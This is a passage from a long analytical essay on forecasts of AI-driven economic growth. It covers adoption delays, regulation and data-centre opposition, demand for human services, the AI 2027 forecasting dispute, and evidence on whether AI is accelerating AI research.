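The delay postpones explosive growth from year 8 to year 12. If firms instead closed about a fifth of the gap each year between the technology they use and the best available, growth would pass 30% about three years late.

A delay has a larger effect if AI companies depend on revenue from other firms to buy chips. In the fastest case from the earlier table of growth paths, better software and a growing stock of chips together make technology infinite after one year. Now suppose that the stock of chips depends on how good AI was a year ago, because customers take a year to adopt and pay for each advance. If A was 1 until the start, the equation becomes

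dA/dt = A(now) · A(one year ago)

Technology then stays finite at every date but still accelerates. A is 2.7 after one year, 15 after two, and about 8,400 after three. Investors could shorten this delay by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, as they already do.

Under the speed limit, by contrast, faster AI progress no longer makes the economy grow faster. If AI keeps accelerating, Narayanan and Kapoor need something like this limit to conclude that change will take decades. Such a limit is plausible if each firm can manage only one major reorganisation every few years. However, new firms can start with the latest technology and take customers from older ones, so the limit for the whole economy depends on how easily they can do so. EIG notes that the United States has fewer fast-growing firms than before, and that the most productive firms have been pulling further ahead of the others.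 Both trends suggest that new methods were spreading more slowly even before AI.

Slow adoption in a single year could reflect either a delay or a limit on how quickly firms can absorb improvements. To tell which, researchers would have to follow several generations of AI and measure how long each takes to go from release to routine use for the same kind of work. If the lag stays the same or shrinks while the improvements get larger, growth should eventually accelerate. If larger improvements take proportionally longer to absorb, firms are close to the limit.

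## Regulation, public opposition and consumer demand

A hospital with AI that diagnoses patients better than its doctors do may still need a doctor to sign every prescription. Firms can use AI only for work it is legally allowed to do, and they gain from the extra output only if someone wants to buy it. Few of the growth models have a separate term for either condition.

### Work that the law reserves for people

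Suppose a medical appointment takes 20 minutes, and AI learns to take the patient's history, make the diagnosis, choose the drug and write the notes. Licensing law still requires a doctor to approve the treatment. If checking the AI's work takes four minutes, each doctor can treat five times as many patients. But if liability law lets patients sue doctors for the AI's mistakes, doctors may spend ten minutes on each check and treat only twice as many patients as before. Better AI does not raise the number of patients each doctor can treat unless the law changes or doctors become less cautious.

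Safety testing mostly delays new drugs. If AI designs a cancer drug in a week, researchers may still have to follow patients for five years to learn whether it extends their lives. Companies can test many drugs at once, so faster discovery eventually brings more treatments, unless there are too few suitable patients for the trials. Planning law can delay a new hospital by years or stop it from being built.

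Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, described a similar situation in law in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that clients need someone to take responsibility for the advice, and that licensing rules keep people in the profession whether or not they do the work better than a machine.

A task that the law reserves for people limits output in the same way as a task that AI cannot do. Health care makes up about 18% of American GDP. If its output stayed constant while everything else grew by 30% a year, total output would at first grow by about 25% a year. Growth would then slow, as in the earlier example of cars and concerts.

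Governments could also slow AI progress itself. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that governments could limit the largest training runs and that copyright rulings could deprive developers of training data. Cunningham and colleagues add that regulation could keep people employed in AI research after AI can replace them. Such a rule would hold back research effort, R in the idea equation.

### Local opposition to data centres

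In the United States, the strongest public resistance so far has been to the buildings that house the chips:

| Quarter of 2026 | What the source counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The second gives the same group's second-quarter figures, as reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The third uses data from a different firm, Relae, summarised in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Of the 16 cancelled projects in that row, local governments formally rejected seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The same quarter a year earlier had seven cancellations. The drop from 75 projects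 to 16 does not show that opposition is fading, because the figures in the first two rows include delayed projects that may still go ahead.

Opposition has also moved beyond individual sites. According to Data Center Watch, legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a ban. AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) reports that voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans in November. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) found that large technology companies have kept pursuing multibillion-dollar projects despite the opposition.

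Storm says companies plan to invest $5 trillion in data centres from 2026 to 2030. If the cancellations continued at $64 billion every three months, they would remove about a quarter of that total over five years. If computing power would otherwise double every year, a quarter less would set AI back by about five months. The real loss is probably smaller, since a developer who loses one site can often build at another. It would be much larger if whole states or countries stopped building.

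Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, argues that explosive growth requires data centres to get permits instantly, and firms and consumers to adapt automatically. These requirements are too strict. In Binder's calculations, an automated economy whose buildings each take two years to become useful still doubles every 1.4 years. Waiting two years for a permit would have a similar effect. Refused permits are a more serious obstacle, because a developer can't overcome them by starting earlier.

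### Whether restraint can last

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Governments would have to keep restrictions in place for decades across most of the world, even though AI that could replace human workers would offer them enormous wealth and a military advantage over rivals. They therefore expect AI regulation to be less like the regulation of nuclear power and more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

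A calculation supports their point about coordination. Suppose half of the world economy bans AI labour and grows by 3% a year, while the other half allows it and grows by 40%. World growth is 21.5% in the first year and passes 30% in the fifth, because the fast-growing half soon makes up most of the economy.

Limits on training also become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the efficiency of image recognition algorithms doubles every 9 to 16 months, and that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years. Even if algorithms improve at the slower rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350,000 in ten years. Governments that wanted to stop such runs would have to monitor far more organisations.

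Their historical example is less convincing. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain eventually lifted the bans. This shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from other countries that want it, but it is little evidence about whether a country can restrict the technology's use at home.

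Domestic restrictions have often lasted a long time. American states have licensed doctors for more than a century, and cities have used zoning to restrict building for about as long. Neither policy needed an international agreement, because most patients want care near home and a house in one city is a poor substitute for a house in another. Doctors and homeowners also benefit from these rules, so they have strong reasons to defend them. Cheaper AI training would not make such rules harder to enforce, since an inspector can visit a hospital more easily than a hidden data centre.

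However, no licensing or zoning rule has ever kept a country from anything like the tenfold increase in output that Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind. The more output a rule prevents, the greater the pressure to repeal it. Phil Trammell, who took part in the Patel interview with Imas, calls licensing and similar barriers "transitional" and expects more efficient AI-run systems to outcompete systems that keep such barriers. That may be right in the long run, but a 30-year transition would keep many services from growing quickly until the 2050s. Regulation is therefore a good reason to expect slower growth in particular industries and countries, but a weaker reason to expect that no large economy will grow explosively.

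### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth will stay modest even if AI becomes extremely capable. The two economists think an explosion in capabilities is already happening and accept that standard growth theory permits double-digit growth. But they consider growth above 10% a year, a much lower bar than explosive growth, extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast.

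One suggestion is that people guess how much richer we will be in 15 years before they guess a growth rate. Being twice as rich would take growth of 4.7% a year, and being ten times as rich would take 16.6%. This helps catch careless forecasts, but it relies on intuitions people formed in an economy growing by about 2% a year.

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

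1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, instead of on goods that still need human workers or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

It isn't clear that all five assumptions are necessary. Binder's automated economy grows by about 26% a year with no new technology except automation, even though a large share of output goes to consumption. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% in 2030 without robots and without better ideas making AI more capable. The fourth assumption would also have to be badly wrong to slow growth much. To reduce growth from 30% to 10%, cyberattacks would have to destroy about 15% of output, with further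 losses on that scale every year.

A list of conditions can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five held would be 17%. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that obstacles to growth are probably correlated, because AI good enough to remove one would help remove others. If the five assumptions always held or failed together, the chance would be 70%.

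Moll, but not Imas, has bet money against explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession does not count. Only humans count towards the population. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, which makes the bet fair if the chance of such growth is 20%.

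The bet's threshold is half the rate that counts as explosive growth, and it applies to only one country, so MacAskill could win without explosive growth occurring. Moll could still win if growth reached 12%, which is well above the range that Moll and Imas consider reasonable.

### Services that people want from people

The second assumption could fail even if AI could do every job. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy made up of products that customers value more because a person was involved. In the Patel interview, Imas gives the example of patients who will pay extra to hear their results from a human doctor, even after AI has taken over the doctor's paperwork and diagnoses.

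Imas and colleagues tested this preference by asking people to bid real money for an art print. When there was one copy, people bid much more if an artist had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids for the artist's print were far lower, while bids for the AI print hardly changed. Imas concludes that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. But one experiment on art is weak evidence of how much people would pay for a human accountant.

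The effect on growth depends on how much people spend on such services. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by spending. If automated production grows by 50% a year and human services do not grow, GDP grows by 40% when human services take a fifth of spending and by 10% when they take four-fifths.

Trammell doubts that human services will take such a large share, because people will also spend money on new products. A Mongolian centuries ago might have predicted that once horses, yurts and yogurt became plentiful, people would spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented more things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Computing may be following the same pattern. Patel notes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though newer chips are much better, because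 AI has created new uses for it.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer a second reply, which allows the preference for human services to last. They calculate how much output would rise if AI made everything else unlimited. The table uses an elasticity of substitution of one-third, which they consider pessimistic:

| Share of tasks that only people can do | Gain if nobody changes jobs | Gain if everybody moves to those tasks | Longest period over which the larger gain gives 30% growth |
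|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5-fold | 89-fold | 17 years |
| 10% | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | 13 years |
| 25% | 2-fold | 8-fold | 8 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu think a share of 5% to 10% is realistic, and that substitution would be easier than this, so they consider human services very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Their larger gains require former programmers and lorry drivers to become therapists and teachers whom customers value as much as the existing ones. The 5% to 10% share is also a guess. Imas says economists lack the data to estimate it, and wants researchers to ask customers how much extra they would pay to keep a person involved in each kind of service.

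Rich people's behaviour is another reason to doubt that human services will dominate. Many reinvest most of their wealth instead of spending it on performers and personal trainers. Trammell expects that if people with an unlimited appetite for investment save the most, they will eventually own most of the wealth, and their money would go mainly to machines.

### Who buys the output if wages fall

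Most people live on their wages, so if AI takes their jobs, firms might produce more than they can sell. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners, who each want at most ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing, so they can't buy anything. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

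Imas turns the story into a simple model:

output = baseline spending / (1 − m)

Here m is the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Suppose workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. Then m is 0.62, and baseline spending of 38 gives an output of 100. If AI cuts the workers' share of income to 5%, m falls to 0.235. Lower prices raise baseline spending only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output therefore falls to 52.

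Imas thinks such a collapse is unlikely, mainly because it requires owners to stop wanting anything. In the model, baseline spending would have to double to keep output at 100, and new products such as life-extending treatments might make that happen. Governments could also use taxes and benefits to restore workers' share of income to 60%, which would bring output to 105 even with machines doing nearly all the work.

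The model's most important omission is investment. Money that owners save normally pays for new factories and data centres, and building them also creates demand. In a second version that includes investment, Imas finds that output can still fall if interest rates cannot drop far enough for firms to use all the savings. Keeping output at 100 would require firms to invest more than half of it, compared with 15% before. That share would be extraordinary today, but it is close to what Binder assumes for an economy in which machines build more machines. If such investments were profitable, low consumption by owners would speed up growth.

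Falling wages could slow growth or speed it up, depending on what owners of capital do with their income. For example, in a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, annual growth is 11.7% or 2.2% depending on how saving responds to automation, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

### What GDP misses when prices collapse

In 1800, lighting a home cost about a day's wage. Imas notes that the real price of light had fallen by a factor of 40,000 by the 1990s. People did not buy 40,000 times as much light, so lighting became a tiny part of the economy. AI could likewise make many other products much cheaper and shrink their share of the economy.

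Statisticians measure growth by adding up quantities at market prices, so a product counts for less as it becomes cheaper. Suppose an economy produces 100 haircuts and 100 units of software, each priced at $1. Software output then rises to 10,000 units, and its price falls to one cent. Total output has risen about fiftyfold at the old prices but has only about doubled at the new ones. American statisticians use the geometric mean of the two, which gives a tenfold increase.

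Now suppose people want only 400 units of software, however cheap it gets. If the price falls steadily to one cent, total output rises by only about a third. The small rise is partly appropriate, because people who have all the software they want gain little from more.

GDP understates the value of a product that is worth much more to people than they pay for it. If AI discovered a $10 pill that replaced a $100,000 treatment and gave each patient ten more healthy years, GDP would count the pill as $10 of output unless statisticians adjusted for the better result. GDP would also include anything the freed doctors and hospital beds produced instead, but not the ten extra years themselves.

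Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such errors could hide explosive growth. They cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, and other studies that put the effect of free services at tenths of a point. They also note that later revisions of GDP are not consistently higher than the first estimates. But the revisions are weak evidence, because the revised figures also leave out what people would have been willing to pay above the market price.

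The estimates for free content are more relevant, but they come from a period when computers changed entertainment and communication much more than health. If AI's main benefits were longer lives and cheap expert advice, people could be far better off while GDP grew by 5%. GDP would be less likely to miss a rapid buildup of factories and robots, since companies buy those at market prices, and the buildup would also show up in energy use and chip production. But Moll's bet depends only on official GDP, so MacAskill could be right about how much AI improves people's lives and still lose $10,000.

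## How the forecasts have compared with events

Moll and MacAskill may have to wait until the end of 2033 to settle their bet on economic growth. Forecasts of AI capability can be checked sooner, because developers release new models every few months and evaluators soon publish scores for them. But a forecast can match the first few scores and still be badly wrong about later ones, because very different curves can pass through the same points.

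### Two curves through four points

Suppose evaluators measure METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, four times in a year and get 15, 29, 57 and 118 minutes. An exponential curve that doubles every four months fits these numbers well. So does a curve whose first doubling takes 4.5 months and whose later doublings each take 10% less time than the one before.

| Months | Measured | Exponential curve | Curve with shrinking doubling times |
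|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 29 minutes | 30 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 8 | 57 minutes | 60 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 12 | 118 minutes | 120 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 24 | | 16 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | | 128 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | | about 600 hours | infinite |

Both curves stay within about 5% of the measurements during the first year, but two years later the curves differ by a factor of 77. The second curve becomes infinite because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on), so infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total.

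A fifth measurement at 24 months would help only if it could distinguish 16 hours from 38. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. To choose between the curves, a modeler therefore needs, besides a good fit, either a reason to expect one shape or a test on data not used to fit the curve.

### The dispute over AI 2027

The second curve comes from a real forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In its month-by-month scenario, AI takes over coding and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

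A supporting model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In one of its two methods, the forecasters extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached the length they thought such a coder would need. One forecaster chose six weeks of work and another chose ten years. Each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last. They then made the dates earlier to account for AI speeding up its own development.

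In this dispute, a physicist was the critic. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, wrote out the equation that the forecasters had described only in words. With their central values it is

horizon = 15 minutes · (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

where t is the number of months since the start. At 45 months the bracket equals zero and the horizon is infinite. After that, the formula gives meaningless complex numbers.

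The starting horizon has no effect on when the curve reaches infinity. A Reddit user replaced 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, and the simulation's most likely date for the arrival of superhuman coders was still mid-2026. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters much more. At 5%, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months instead of 45. The forecasters used exactly 10% in every simulation, although they drew other parameters at random.

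titotal also found the reasons for this shape weak. The forecasters argued that moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. That may not be true of language models, which learn from examples, because long projects have fewer examples to learn from. The forecasters also pointed out that METR's horizon had recently grown faster than before. But many other curves also grow faster than an exponential, and a single change to a faster exponential would look the same.

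A third argument even supported the opposite of the forecasters' conclusion. They noted that companies now release models sooner after finishing them. But if GPT-4 came out seven months after it was finished and later models came out after only one, the models were further apart in development than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower.

The remaining objection was that the forecasters had set the starting horizon and doubling time to match recent progress, without fitting them to METR's whole series, and had done very little to check the model against the past. They also started every simulation from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements have wide margins of error.

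Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique before publication and accepted some of it. Lifland agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and an updated version of the model let the 10% vary. Lifland still considered the model the "least bad" available, and thought that publishing it would let others see the reasoning and improve on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a model has to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. *The practical value of flawed models* partly defends the model, but its author had set the probability of the disputed curve to about zero when running the code.

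Lifland and titotal could both be right, since the best available model may still provide very little information about dates. The objection to the curve is strong, because a forecast that hardly changes when AI starts out 60 billion times less capable cannot depend much on evidence about AI.

### What the forecasters changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the AI Futures Model, which relates the time horizon to effective compute instead of directly to calendar time. If growth in chips or research slows, the horizon also grows more slowly. The horizon can still become infinite if each doubling takes less effective compute than the last, but the date now depends on how quickly effective compute grows.

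This did not settle which curve to use. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that people strongly disagree about its shape and that the choice can lead to vastly different predictions. They also doubt whether any finite time horizon corresponds to fully automated coding. They therefore added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute fully automated coding will take. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses the speed-up that AI gives programmers and assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady pace. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today, the next three doublings would make them 2, 3 and 5 times as fast.

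This replaces a disputed curve with a simpler one that is still an assumption. METR's *Notes* include another simplification, by Thomas Kwa, which reduces the AI Futures Model to eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Fewer parameters make it easier to see which assumption produces the date.

### A reviewer's warning about Davidson's model

An unnamed reviewer gave a similar warning about Davidson's 2023 report in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer called the work close to the best possible of its kind, but said its assumptions about functional form "could just be completely off", and compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft.

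Davidson calculates effective compute by multiplying hardware by software. The reviewer objected that software might work better as an exponent. In one set of experiments, switching from LSTMs to transformers had the same effect as raising training compute, measured as a multiple of a small reference amount, to the power 1.18, so the benefit grows with the size of the training run. If training grows from 10^24 to 10^36 operations, multiplication understates effective compute by a factor of about 150. With three such design changes, the factor would be more than three million. Gundlach and colleagues later found the same kind of scale-dependent gain in their own experiments.

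The reviewer also expected the model to miss changes that do more than raise efficiency, such as methods that let an AI reason step by step before answering. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about that time on three of the four measures it examines. On the fourth, a straight line did best. Epoch AI compared several curve shapes by how well they predicted data left out of the fit, which is a much better test than how well they matched the data used to fit them.

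The reviewer suggested starting Davidson's model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years. The reviewer also suggested listing the model's earliest surprising predictions that anyone could check, perhaps for 2027. That list would have been useful because a forecaster who chooses the tests afterwards can easily favour the ones the model passes.

### How AI 2027 did

The authors of *AI 2027* did make predictions that others could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared some of them with what happened:

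| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75%.

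The time horizon shows how much such a grade depends on which forecast curve is used. It had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph that the team had shared, which contained an error. The forecast was therefore on target if judged by the model run, but about 50% too fast if judged by the graph.

Other forecasters have erred in both directions. Respondents to a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite predicted that the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 would be 88%, but it was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but much slower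 than an eight-hour horizon would have required.

Over longer periods, underestimates seem to have been more common. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. But he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, citing the Forecasting Research Institute's review of their accuracy. METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, was also too slow. *METR Time Horizons* reports that recent models have doubled it about every three and a half months. Over two years, the old trend gives an 11-fold increase and the new one more than a hundredfold.

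This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI is about to stop improving. It is weaker evidence for a takeoff, because progress could also exceed forecasts year after year if it were exponential and faster than forecasters assumed, without AI speeding up its own development.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Takeoff models predict that AI will speed up its own development. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speedup, which would be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

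Their own model had not predicted this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version gave under 4% probability to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human team, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Several methods give similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
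|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Steady improvement in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic and all of them assume that recent trends will continue. This group's forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. By the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

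If the 1.7-fold figure is right, it supports the takeoff models, which predict that AI will contribute more and more to its own improvement. But it does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, a loop with a strength of only 0.41, far below the threshold of 1, would eventually multiply outside improvements by 1.7. Repeating METR's estimate every few months would be valuable, because it would show whether the speed-up is rising, which would be more informative than a single high estimate.

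AI may also have caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change, and Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later. On this reading, a new method sped up each company's progress once, and no feedback loop is needed to explain either change.

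### The break in OpenAI's pretraining data

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published another kind of evidence, a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Raschka (2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Evaluators show the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other word, and average the results. A probability of 50% scores 0.69 and one of 25% scores 1.39, so a lower score means better prediction.

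OpenAI's figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

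The data therefore count against claims that pretraining had run out of room to improve. It is much less clear whether AI caused the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and fixed the problem around March 2026. It then applied two years of accumulated human research at once and began to use computing power that it could have used earlier. If so, the steep line reflects OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten once the company has used up the backlog.

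Some of the bend may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz notes that the test sample is small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, but he doubts that this explains the result. An error from the 2024 change could distort the earlier line, but it would not by itself create a bend in 2026.

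Broader tests of capability show no matching break in trend. The best models' score on Epoch AI's index rose from 147 in April 2025 to 159 in March 2026, about a point a month, and later results stayed on that trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next word without improving as much on tests that allow long reasoning.

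The two measures have also diverged in the other direction. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, the 22-point gap is equivalent to more than a twentyfold increase in training compute, a gain that does not appear in the pretraining scores. A takeoff model tested only against pretraining scores would have failed in 2024 and succeeded in 2026, whereas testing it against the broader index would have given nearly the opposite results.

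### Better algorithms or more chips

Many forecasts rely on outside estimates of how much computing power companies use for training. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high.

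This suggests that some compute-centric models have the wrong inputs, though it does not refute such models in general, because effective compute includes the efficiency of algorithms. Davidson, for example, assumed that the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run would triple every year once AI's value became clear. But in early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year before. AI still improved quickly over that year.

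Overestimating computing power also makes algorithms look less important. Suppose effective compute has grown 100-fold. If outsiders think training compute grew tenfold, they attribute the other factor of ten to algorithms. If training compute only doubled, algorithms improved 50-fold, and the same research effort implies a return to research 1.7 times as high. Kaplan's statement is therefore modest evidence for a software intelligence explosion. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a laboratory can use many chips on experiments without training a larger model.

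How much progress is credited to algorithms rather than chips also depends partly on definitions, because a gain that appears only in large training runs depends on both. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such gains weaken the case for an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips. But Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, and if so, their training runs grow too little between measurements for the effect to be large.

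"Algorithmic progress" can also include better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, so the results would not show most of the benefit of methods that work best at large scale. The finding still matters for the idea equation, in which research effort produces all progress in A. If much of the progress came from buying or collecting data, adding AI researchers would speed it up only if they could also produce better data.

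### Why capability scores do not test GDP forecasts

A takeoff model could predict all these scores correctly and still be wrong about economic growth. The scores measure what AI can do, while its effect on GDP also depends on adoption, investment and the tasks that people still have to do. Even the successful revenue forecast is weak evidence about GDP, since $20 billion is less than 0.02% of world output.

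Ordinary growth today is not strong evidence against the models. In Davidson's median simulation, output grows at about today's rate ten years before full automation, and growth becomes explosive only in the last two or three years. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, growth barely changes for decades. Both are compatible with world growth of 3% in 2026, although their forecasts for the 2030s differ widely.

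Davidson's reviewer saw another reason to test the two parts separately. Technology can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. The report tried to allow for slow deployment by assuming a smaller gap between partial and full automation. In the reviewer's view, this might give the right length for the takeoff but the wrong path for growth during it. Comparing the forecast with AI's actual capabilities would not reveal such a mistake.

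Few of the models predict GDP for dates near enough to check soon. *GATE* does, but the investment forecast from its default settings has already proved wrong, and the growth forecast for 2027 almost certainly will too. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for the American economy differ little through 2027 but widely by 2030. GDP figures for 2028 and 2029 should therefore be the first to distinguish them, and by then capability scores will show whether AI progress followed the path each scenario assumed.

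## What the sceptical models leave out

Models that predict only small effects from AI also leave things out. The lowest well-known forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he expects AI to raise total factor productivity in the United States by less than 1% over ten years. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, total factor productivity in American private business has grown by more than that per year, on average, since 1950.

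### Acemoglu's multiplication

The estimate relies on Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small improvements. If something accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy saves 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the inputs from Acemoglu's 2024 draft. AI can affect 20% of tasks, and within ten years it will pay to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. For each of these tasks, AI saves 27% of the labour cost. The result implies that labour makes up about 57% of total cost:

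0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.71%

That adds about 0.07 percentage points to growth each year. Acemoglu then lowers the total to 0.53%, because the measured savings come from tasks that are easy to learn. He expects AI to save less on tasks where the right decision depends on context.

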